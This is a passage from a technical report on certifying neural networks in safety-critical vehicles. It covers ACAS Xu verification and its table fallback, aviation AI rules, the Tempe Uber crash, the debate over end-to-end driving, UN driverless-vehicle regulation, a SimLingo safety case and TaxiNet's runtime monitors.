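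For a larger network, Reluplex writes every weighted sum as a linear equation and uses the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving large sets of linear equations and inequalities. But each unit follows one formula when it is on and another when it is off, and trying every combination for 300 units could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex therefore lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate these formulas, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for a unit that has needed repair five times. It also tightens the bounds on each quantity along the way, as in the small example. Once it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined whether each remaining unit was on or off.

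Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, each on the networks to which it applied.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores well | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | Each proved for 42 |
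| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for 1 |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | Each proved for 1 |

The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network contradicted the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. They would then have to repeat all the proofs for that network.

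The researchers treated the 35 failures of property 2 differently. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so a drone that is already turning may receive another turning advisory even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable. That may well be right, but it means they dropped a requirement after seeing the results.

They also tested whether small changes to the inputs could change the advisory at five points. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in the network's scaled inputs could do so, but at the other two, a change of 0.05 was enough. These results apply only near those five points. The researchers could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks.

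Proofs of this kind take a lot of computing time. Proving Property 6 for one network took 50 hours. The problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of units. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the rounding errors small, so its results are less certain than mathematical proofs.

Newer tools are much faster. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds on a network's outputs and splits units into cases only where the bounds are too loose. The ACAS Xu networks are a standard test in that competition, and the leading tools now prove or disprove most of the properties tested on them within minutes. Other work extends the methods to different network layouts. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, covers convolutional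 networks, which usually process images.

Faster verification does not help much when nobody can state the property to be proved. For an image classifier, engineers usually prove that small changes to one picture leave the answer unchanged. They cannot prove that a network detects every pedestrian, because they have no formula for which combinations of pixels show one. For ACAS Xu, they can express a condition such as "near and approaching from the left" as a range of distances and angles.

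### When the table breaks the requirements

A clear requirement can still be wrong. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked the ten properties against the table itself. Six held throughout. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 failed for some previous advisories, and in each case they found a situation where the table actually gives the forbidden advice.

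This doesn't overturn the earlier proofs. Katz and colleagues tested property 5 on only one of the 45 networks, and they never obtained an answer for property 7. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but the 2026 study stored only the final advisories, so it must have tested something slightly different. The result for property 8 fits the earlier work. The table satisfies the property and the network did not, which supports the view that the network's violation was an error in copying the table.

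It is harder to decide which standard should take precedence when the table and a stated property disagree. If the table defines correct behaviour, a network that satisfies property 7 where the table violates it is wrong. If the properties take precedence, the table has faults, and a perfect copy would have them too. The mistake would then lie in the designers' assumptions, as in the A320 accident at Warsaw. Here those assumptions are the probabilities and costs from which the designers calculated the table, and checking a network against the table cannot test them.

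### Keeping the table where the proof fails

The comparison with the table also suggested that the networks are least accurate where accuracy matters most, in situations that require a turn. Boniol and colleagues tested one network for each previous advisory. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 percent of situations where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it is a turn. These figures are much lower than those of Julian and his co-authors, partly, perhaps, because the networks were trained on a different table. The 2026 table has about 90 million situations for each previous advisory, while the one used for training had 120 million in total.

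Whatever the true rate, a designer can avoid relying on the network where it is unreliable. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes a hybrid controller that does this by combining the networks with selected parts of the table. The engineers divide the input range into small boxes and use formal verification to check, for each box, whether the network's advice is always acceptable by the standard of the table. The network handles the boxes where this is proved, and the table handles the rest.

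The fallback does not depend on anything learned, unlike SMIRK's check for unfamiliar input. The engineers decide before the flight which boxes the network may handle, and ordinary code looks up the answer during the flight. A fault in the weights cannot disable that code the way the failure of one task disabled Toyota's fail-safes. The argument still depends on the verification tool, because a false proof would let the drone use the network in a box where its advice is bad.

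This safety depends on a detailed specification. The table gives an acceptable answer for every box, so the engineers can check the network against it and fall back on it when the check fails. A network that steers by camera images, such as the taxiing aid TaxiNet, has no table of correct answers.

Keeping parts of the table alongside the networks takes more memory. Boniol and colleagues cite about 65 MB for the networks and the retained parts together, compared with about 0.5 MB for the nine networks that replace one of the five tables. The 65 MB figure comes from a setting in which one of the table's inputs is fixed, so a complete system could need more.

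The researchers' own alternative contains no learned component. They converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that stores identical branches only once. Each diagram gives exactly the same advisory as its table in every listed situation. The five diagrams take up about 12 MB as compiled programs, well below the 120 MB that older avionics could hold. Under the decision gate that Salay and Czarnecki proposed for cars, a developer would then have trouble justifying a network at all. Her one remaining good argument would be that ACAS Xu needs scores to choose a turn when there are several intruders, and the diagrams do not store them.

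The largest diagram has 483,638 nodes, and the generated programs come to about 1.5 million lines of C. A reviewer could not read them all but doesn't need to, because the researchers compared the programs' output with every entry in the tables. When an exact specification exists and a computer can check the programs against all of it, the argument doesn't depend on whether people can follow the internal structure.

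| Part | In the hybrid ACAS Xu | What a developer can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | Choice of network, early-ending penalty, switch to the table | All of it, under DO-178C as written |
| Interfaces | Seven physical inputs, five scores | What every number means, though adjustments to the scores depend on how the network was trained |
| Network layout | 45 networks of six hidden layers | The division into 45, by its effect on speed; the number of layers, by trial |
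| Weights | 13,305 per network | No single weight, but some properties of all of them together |
| Training data and process | The table's scores, a special loss function | Complete at the table's own points, silent between them |
| Specification of the task | The table, or the stated properties | Either one precisely, but they disagree in places |

The researchers divided the task among 45 networks to save time, not to make the system easier to understand, although the result looks modular. Boniol and colleagues found that the time until loss of vertical separation has little influence on the advisory, and they doubt that it was the best quantity to base the division on.

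### What European aviation rules ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded to the break in traceability by asking for evidence about training. It calls this approach learning assurance. The usual development process for aircraft systems has the shape of a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, extends the V into a W. It adds steps for managing the data, planning and carrying out the training, verifying the learning process, converting the trained model into a form that can run on the aircraft, and verifying the model again in that form. Another step is an independent check of the data and the learning, and none of the added steps requires an explanation of individual weights.

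EASA (2026) gives its reasons in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The agency accepts that requirements may not fully determine how a learned system behaves, and says that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it. Developers should therefore show how they selected and labelled the data, that the data are representative, and that the model is robust and generalises (works on inputs it has not seen). They must also explain the system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs in as much detail as the situation requires. For ACAS Xu, much of this would be unusually easy, because the table supplies the training data and lets developers measure the networks' error at every point in the table.

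None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, setting out general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them. An ACAS Xu that advised a remote pilot would probably be covered, but one that turned the drone without supervision might belong to EASA's third level, advanced automation. EASA added guidance for that level in a concept paper released for comment in June 2026. Comments on the proposed rules closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

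The industry standard that would be used alongside DO-178C is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE's members sent about 1,800 comments on the draft they voted on in early 2025. The committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists it as under development.

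The draft shown in the SAE International and EUROCAE slides treats one or more models and their data processing as a single unit for assurance. Developers set requirements for this unit from outside, including requirements for its performance and data. The slides say that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This plainly favours behavioural evidence inside the unit, while existing standards still govern the structure around it. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* offers assurance-case patterns for meeting the new standard and applies them to ACAS Xu.

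The committee limited the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excluded any use above level C, where DO-178C requires tests to run every statement but no stricter code coverage. A developer whose hazard analysis put the ACAS Xu networks at level A or B could not use the new standard for them. She might argue that the networks need a lower level in a hybrid design because the retained table and the switch provide the guarantee, but she would then have to develop both to the higher level.

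## Automated driving with and without internal module boundaries

The networks in SMIRK and ACAS Xu each do one job, behind interfaces that engineers specified. Several companies now want approval for cars in which one jointly trained network does nearly all the driving, so an assessor would find few such interfaces inside. The older, modular kind of automated car is not necessarily safe. The best-documented fatal crash of an automated test car involved one, and most of the faults that investigators described were in parts that people had written.

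### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, uses the system's records to describe the last seconds before the crash in detail.

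Uber's system worked in stages. A lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras detected objects. The perception stage tracked each object and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The prediction stage assigned each object a likely goal, such as continuing along its lane, and combined that goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. If that path crossed the car's own, the planner changed the car's speed or direction.

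| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the next lane |
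| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

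The system detected the woman early enough but never identified that she was crossing. A program needs at least two positions to tell which way an object is moving, but Uber's system ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. After each change, it had only one position, so it relied on the goal assigned to the new class. For a bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to travel along the lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary.

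The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. If it had classified the woman as a pedestrian for long enough, it might still have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

The system also had special rules for emergencies, defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act, without warning her of the delay. Uber had added the delay because it feared violent braking for nonexistent hazards. After that second, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

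The delay probably mattered less than the late prediction. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration and would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. If the system had predicted her path when it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car would have had about 50 metres to stop and could have done so in about 42 without exceeding either limit.

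The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation somewhat favoured Volvo's system by assuming that its sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at constant speed.

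### Faults in the rules and a fault in the classifier

Reading code would not have shown the engineers why a learned classifier kept changing its answer, but it could have revealed most of the other faults.

| Fault | Where it lay | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The classification kept changing and was never "pedestrian" | Learned classifier | Tests with people pushing bicycles at night |
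| Each change discarded the earlier positions | Interface between classification and prediction | Reading the rule and asking how often classifications change |
| "Other" objects counted as stationary | Prediction rule | Reading the rule |
| Pedestrians had no goal away from crosswalks | Specification | Comparing the list of goals with how people really cross roads |
| The system waited a second without warning the operator | Emergency rule | Working through the sequence at 45 mph |
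| The system would not brake hard just to soften a collision | Emergency rule | Reading the rule |
| The factory braking was off | Interface with the car | Listing the functions the car lost when Uber's system took over |

The second fault is the most instructive. In terms of the contracts that McGeorge and Glomsrud wrote for their ferry, the prediction stage assumed that an object's classification would be stable, and no other component guaranteed this. A reviewer could have noticed the gap without inspecting any weights, but would have needed test results to know how serious it was, because discarding old positions does little harm if the classifier changes its answer for only one object in a thousand. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when it is reclassified, which makes classifier mistakes much less dangerous but does not reduce their frequency.

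Each rule had some justification. Unnecessary hard braking is dangerous, as SMIRK's developers also found. Volvo and Uber also had reasons for switching off the factory system. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. A reviewer might have accepted each of these choices separately and missed their combined effect.

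Road testing had not been enough either. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. If each trip was a full lap of 11.2 miles, the fleet had covered about 560,000 miles, which is a small sample for an event as rare as a fatal crash.

The NTSB concluded that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators contributed to it. So it would be wrong to blame the crash on software structure alone. Engineers could describe Uber's system stage by stage, with named classes and written rules, but this did not protect the woman because nobody acted on what the description showed. The description did let investigators explain the failure with timing accurate to a few hundredths of a second.

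### What disappears in an end-to-end system

In a modular system the list of detected objects is what the planner works from. If engineers delete a pedestrian from the list, the planner behaves as though she isn't there. Write x for the sensor data, h for the program that makes the list, and g for the planner:

plan = g(h(x))

An end-to-end system may still show passengers or engineers a picture of nearby cars and people. Often, though, a network f first turns the sensor data into a long row of numbers, z, and two other parts of the network then use z separately:

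z = f(x), plan = g(z), list = h(z)

In this design the planner does not use the list, so deleting a pedestrian from it would leave the plan unchanged. The list could also be correct while the planner ignored the information in z that a person was ahead. In Tempe, the recorded prediction that a bicycle would travel along the next lane explained why the car drove on, because the planner took that prediction as input. A similar record from a system of the second kind would be evidence of what information z contained, but not of whether that information affected the driving.

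In some intermediate designs, the planner receives both the list and z. An assessor could test how much the list matters by deleting pedestrians from it in a thousand recorded scenes and counting how often the plan changes. If the plan changes in 950 scenes, the list explains much of the planner's behavior, but if it changes in only 20, the list has little effect, even though the design diagram shows it as an input to the planner.

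Another difficulty with joint training is that a module can come to depend on its neighbour's errors. Suppose one module estimates the distance to an obstacle as the true distance times a weight u, and the planner multiplies that estimate by its own weight v. Both weights should be 1. Training starts with u = 0.5 and v = 1, and the loss is the squared error in the planner's final figure. The loss depends only on the product uv, so training stops when uv = 1. If training proceeds in very small steps, u² − v² stays constant at 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the weights end at about u = 0.83 and v = 1.20.

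For an obstacle 40 metres away, the first module now reports about 33 metres and the planner corrects this to 40, so the system as a whole is right. But an assessor who tested the first module separately would call it faulty. A supplier who replaced it with a perfectly accurate one would make the car less safe, because the planner would turn a correct 40 metres into 48.

Developers can prevent this by adding a second loss that penalises errors in the reported distance, which pushes u towards 1. Many end-to-end systems include such losses for tasks like detecting objects or predicting their movement. These losses constrain only labelled quantities, and z may contain thousands of unlabelled numbers. A diagram with boxes marked "perception" and "planning" can therefore fairly describe what the developer hoped each part would do without reliably describing what it does.

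| Part | Uber's system in 2018 | A jointly trained driving network |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | Tracking, prediction and emergency rules | Sensor and vehicle software, perhaps a separate braking function |
| Interfaces | Class, position and predicted path, each with a plain meaning | Sensor data in and a path out, with mostly unlabelled numbers between |
| Network layout | Matters for the learned stages | Matters for nearly the whole driving task |
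| Weights | Affect driving through a few named outputs | Affect driving directly |
| Training data and process | Mostly labelled objects | Mostly recorded driving, with extra losses the developer chose |
| Specification of the task | Partly written down as classes, goals and rules | Mostly contained in the examples |

The car industry's principles of hierarchy, cohesion and low coupling apply to much less in the right-hand column, because most of what they would govern has moved from the first two rows into the weights.

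### The case against hand-designed interfaces

Wayve, a London company, and Tesla are the best-known developers of end-to-end driving. Their main argument is that every interface designed by people discards information. A list entry that contains only a class, a position and a speed cannot record that a cyclist is looking over her shoulder, or that a man at the kerb has just waved the car on. Designers have to guess which facts a planner will need, and cars keep encountering situations for which they guessed wrong.

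The Tempe crash illustrates this side's argument. Uber's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system then had to assign her to one of four classes, none of which was a person walking with a bicycle. A planner with access to the raw sensor data might have learned from similar cases that such an object tends to cross the road, however it is classified.

Part of this argument is a matter of logic. Anyone who has the full data x can compute the summary h(x), and so can build any planner that uses it. The best possible planner with access to x is therefore at least as good as the best possible planner with access only to h(x). This does not determine which planner a company will actually get from a limited set of examples. A summary that removes irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, can make a good planner easier to learn and stop it from relying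 on that detail.

Separate training also optimises modules for something other than good driving. A detector's loss may count a missed parked car 90 metres away as heavily as a missed child directly ahead, though missing the child is far worse. Training the whole system together weights each error by its effect on the final path, or at least on the developer's score for that path. Some benefits are commercial. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan told the UN working group on automated driving in a paper that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, because they depend less on detailed maps.

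### The case for keeping them

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, has long defended designs with separate parts. Its strongest argument is that separate parts can reduce the testing needed to support a safety claim. Suppose a system must have no more than one dangerous perception failure in 100 million hours. Testers would need about 300 million hours without a failure to support that claim for a single system. If a camera subsystem and a radar-and-lidar subsystem each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours. Testers would then need only about 30,000 failure-free hours for each subsystem.

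The combined failure rate depends on the two failing independently. If one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that affects both, such as a type of pedestrian that neither development team thought of, the combined rate rises to about one in a million hours, a hundred times the target. Uber's car had three kinds of sensor, but its software fused their data into one classification and one predicted path, so the car did not have three independent chances to stop. A joint network that merges all the sensor data early would have the same weakness and make it harder to measure.

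The other argument is about finding and repairing faults. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because the system had recorded its classifications and predictions, and Uber's engineers could then change the rule about discarded positions without retraining the classifier. An end-to-end developer would normally add similar scenes to the training data. That may work well, but it can alter the car's behaviour in unrelated situations, so the developer has to test everything again. Japan's paper lists much the same concerns: it is hard to see how the system reaches decisions, to reproduce its behaviour, and to find the root cause of an accident.

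End-to-end developers can reply that they can replay a recorded crash through the network thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, until they find which feature of the scene mattered. This is an advantage over investigating a human driver, and it may give an engineer all they need for a repair. It is less useful for predicting the next failure, whereas anyone who knew that objects classified as "other" were treated as stationary could have listed dozens of dangerous situations in an afternoon.

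The two sides disagree mostly about whether readable interfaces prevent more accidents than they cause by discarding important information. There is very little public evidence on this. Some companies avoid choosing between the two approaches. NVIDIA, for example, runs a conventional driving system alongside an end-to-end one.

### Tesla's Dutch approval

A regulator may treat the same network differently depending on who is responsible for the driving. With driver assistance, a human remains the driver and has to watch the road, even if she can take her hands off the wheel, whereas an automated driving system performs the whole driving task while it is active. UN Regulation No. 171 covers a class of driver-assistance systems, and a separate new regulation covers automated driving systems.

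The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had approved Tesla's supervised system by the end of April 2026. The driver stays responsible under supervision, so the approval does not mean that RDW judged the network able to drive by itself. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group based in Brussels, warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could within weeks allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe, based on one country's decision. In June, ETSC wrote to EU transport ministers about the system and cited a crash in the United States as a sign of a gap in European oversight.

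These objections are to the procedure and would also apply to a modular system, but they are stronger against a learned one. A written rule about giving way works the same in Utrecht and Naples, so a second country can read it and decide whether it suits local roads. If the rule exists only in the weights, the second country has to rely on the first country's tests, which may have included few of the situations its own drivers meet.

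A supervised system uses the driver as a runtime monitor. A fault in the network's weights can't disable the driver, but it is hard to stay attentive when the network has driven well for weeks, because there is less and less reason to watch. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She was a trained employee, instructed to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, yet she spent 34 percent of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads. An operator who looks down that often would be watching for only about two thirds of sudden failures, however well she reacted to those.

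In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA raised a related worry that ordinary drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving, and then either distrust it and switch it off or trust it too much and stop paying attention. An assessor who accepts the driver as the safeguard therefore needs evidence about drivers, which a description of the software cannot provide, whether or not the software is modular.

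### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles, but is not in force yet. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the countries that take part in the agreement. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

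According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life, and their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility standards. They must also provide a safety case. The system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and under the guidance that accompanies the regulation, manufacturers are expected to explain how they determined what such a driver would do.

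In March, a Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This leaves developers much of the choice of argument, much as the Common Criteria lets them name their own standard for good structure. However, the UN's benchmark, a careful driver, concerns behaviour.

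The regulation comes closest to the first of the three duties that a demand for structural justification can contain. The draft guidance covers system descriptions, so an assessor can expect an account of what the system consists of. The group doesn't appear to have decided whether end-to-end systems need anything more. Japan's paper, prepared for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, proposes that the group first identify the problems, then discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then consider changing the text.

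Any such requirement would have to fit the terms of reference for the group's next phase, which call for proposals that are "performance based and technology neutral" by January 2029. A rule that every car must have separate perception and planning modules would be hard to reconcile with that. A rule that investigators must be able to find out what a system had detected before a crash might be acceptable, since it would apply to every design. End-to-end developers would find this second rule much harder to satisfy than developers of modular systems would, particularly if regulators accepted only outputs used to make the driving decision, rather than outputs that only report on it.

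Gaps in the text matter more because there are so few fixed tests. A British paper from September, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identified some requirements with no specific provision for assessing them and some assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. Another British paper considered letting a supplier get a driving system approved as a separate unit, before it goes into any particular car. This could avoid repeated assessments, but it would be difficult to divide the requirements between the supplier and the carmaker, each might withhold information, and legal responsibility could be unclear. Such problems can be serious, as in Uber's car, where the driving system and the vehicle came from different companies and had no agreed way to share the brakes.

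For AI, the Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system alongside their existing ones for safety and cybersecurity. It would use organisational processes instead of technical requirements to cover data, model development, verification, change control and monitoring. This would include the training data and process, which structural rules usually ignore. Manufacturers would not need AI test procedures for each product or new approval for each model update. However, an auditor who checks only that the company followed its process might never learn that an updated network handles cyclists worse than the old one. A separate UN group on AI is compiling a catalogue of risks that includes model architecture and training, and it plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

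Monitoring vehicles in service can find some of these problems without any view of the internals. The European Commission reported on two simple indicators, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, using data from ordinary driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving and the time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A regulator could calculate both for any car, regardless of its internal design. However, the indicators were tested on human drivers, and an automated system may fail with less warning.

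### A safety case for SimLingo

The UN regulation depends heavily on the safety case, so it matters what a developer can put in one when the system has no internal boundaries. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model. A VLA model takes in images and text, and produces driving actions and explanations in ordinary language. SimLingo drives in a simulator using a camera and can follow instructions such as "overtake" or "turn left".

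A passenger who can instruct the car may ask for something dangerous, a hazard that SMIRK and Uber's car did not have. If she tells the car to reverse while someone is behind it, the car should refuse.

The researchers began with a standard hazard analysis. They listed five functions of the system:

1. Process camera information properly.
2. Reach the destination.
3. Comment on the driving situation.
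4. Align the "action space", which concerns the match between language and driving.
5. Reject dangerous instructions.

They then listed nine driving scenarios: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, keeping a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. For each function they asked how it might fail and what would happen in each scenario, then graded the risk much as ISO 26262 does.

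Ordinary hazard analysis considers only what can go wrong. Yu and colleagues added "safe events", the expected results of following a harmless instruction. Without them, a car that refused every instruction would have a perfect record of rejecting dangerous ones.

The top claim of the safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe under stated conditions, such as the simulator, the single type of sensor and the random behaviour of other road users. The claims below it concern the system's functions. The researchers developed two of these into reusable patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones, and divided each by driving scenario. A developer keeps dividing the claims until each is small enough to support with evidence from the system's documents and outputs.

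The safety case for SMIRK contained claims about a detector, its training data and the check for unfamiliar images, whereas the SimLingo case contains claims about what the car does. There is no point inside SimLingo's network where a tester could compare a perception module's output with the right answer, although the case's first function sounds like a claim about such a module. The tester can only put the car in front of a red light and see whether it stops. If it doesn't, the test won't show whether the network failed to detect the light or detected it but didn't stop the car.

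Yu and colleagues write that explanations like the network's commentary help passengers understand the vehicle and feel safer. In a safety argument, the commentary raises the same question as the list of detected objects on a display. "I am slowing down for a pedestrian" is evidence about the car's decision only if the decision would have been different without whatever produced the sentence. The commentary could fit the scene even if the network generated its words and its braking from different features of the image.

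An argument divided by scenarios is also harder to check for completeness than one divided by components. An engineer can list all the components of a modular system, because somebody designed them, and check that the argument covers each one, but no such check exists for traffic. The nine scenarios are all manoeuvres of the car itself. A woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road would fall under "keeping a constant speed" or "slowing down", and neither heading would prompt a developer to test for her. The case mentions pedestrians who behave randomly, but as a condition of the simulation and not as a scenario.

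The patterns are at an early stage. Their designers plan to extend them to ambiguous or hostile instructions, conflicts between different kinds of input, and explainability, and to try them on other driving models. The case would be more convincing with more scenarios and with test results for each claim, including how often SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions and how often it refuses harmless ones. But these additions would all be behavioural evidence. The developer can make structural claims only about what surrounds the network, such as a separate braking system that works even when the network is wrong.

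## TaxiNet: a learned component enclosed by monitors

A developer who cannot justify a network's weights can assume that the network may give any answer at any moment, and justify only the structure of the simpler parts around it that detect danger and take over. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images and the ACAS Xu hybrid's return to its table both use this approach. TaxiNet is an experimental network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway, and engineers based its whole safety argument on this approach.

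The work was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Boeing set the taxiing problem, and a team that included Darren Cofer of the avionics company Collins Aerospace designed the monitors.

### The network and its task

TaxiNet takes a picture of the taxiway as input and outputs two numbers: the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. Ordinary code uses both to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The version in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) has 24 layers, including five convolutional layers, which check every part of an image for the same small patterns, and three dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units.

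*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) states the safety requirement for a taxiing drone as |CTE| < 2 m, where CTE is the true cross-track error, not the network's estimate. Engineers can measure that distance. But the study treats obstacles separately, so an aircraft could meet this requirement and still hit a parked truck.

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) acknowledged that a network cannot meet DO-178C's traceability rule and may contain functions that nobody intended. He left any such functions in place and designed the rest of the system so that they could not affect safety.

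### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

This approach goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software without having to trust it. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple, well-understood one as backup. A decision module switches to the backup while the backup can still return the system to safety. Phan, Grosu and colleagues adapted the scheme to neural networks in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020).

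The switch has to come early. Suppose the fallback for a taxiing aircraft is to brake in a straight line. If its speed is v, its braking is a, its angle to the centreline is θ and its present offset is y, it stops at an offset of

y + (v² / 2a) × sin θ

An aircraft on the line but pointing 5 degrees away from it, travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs 25 metres to stop and ends up 2.2 metres off the line, which is outside the limit. At 5 metres per second, it needs 6.25 metres and ends up about half a metre off. A monitor that waited for the offset to reach 2 metres would act too late in both cases.

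The standard ASTM F3269-17 applies the idea to drones that contain "complex functions", which Cofer took to include learned components. His slides linked the standard to a 2013 study of run-time assurance for the US Air Force. According to Cofer, the aim was to develop the standard until the US aviation regulator, the FAA, would accept the monitors and the architecture as sufficient. A developer could then keep changing the complex function without having the aircraft certified again. This would save a lot of work when engineers retrain a network often.

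### Three estimates of one distance

Cofer listed four places where a monitor can check for problems: the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, and the state of the whole system. The TaxiNet design relies mainly on monitoring the system's state. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's offset without using the network, and a selector continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence.

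| Monitor | How it estimates the offset | When the selector uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity that GPS reports | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or its error is larger |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When both of the others are unavailable |

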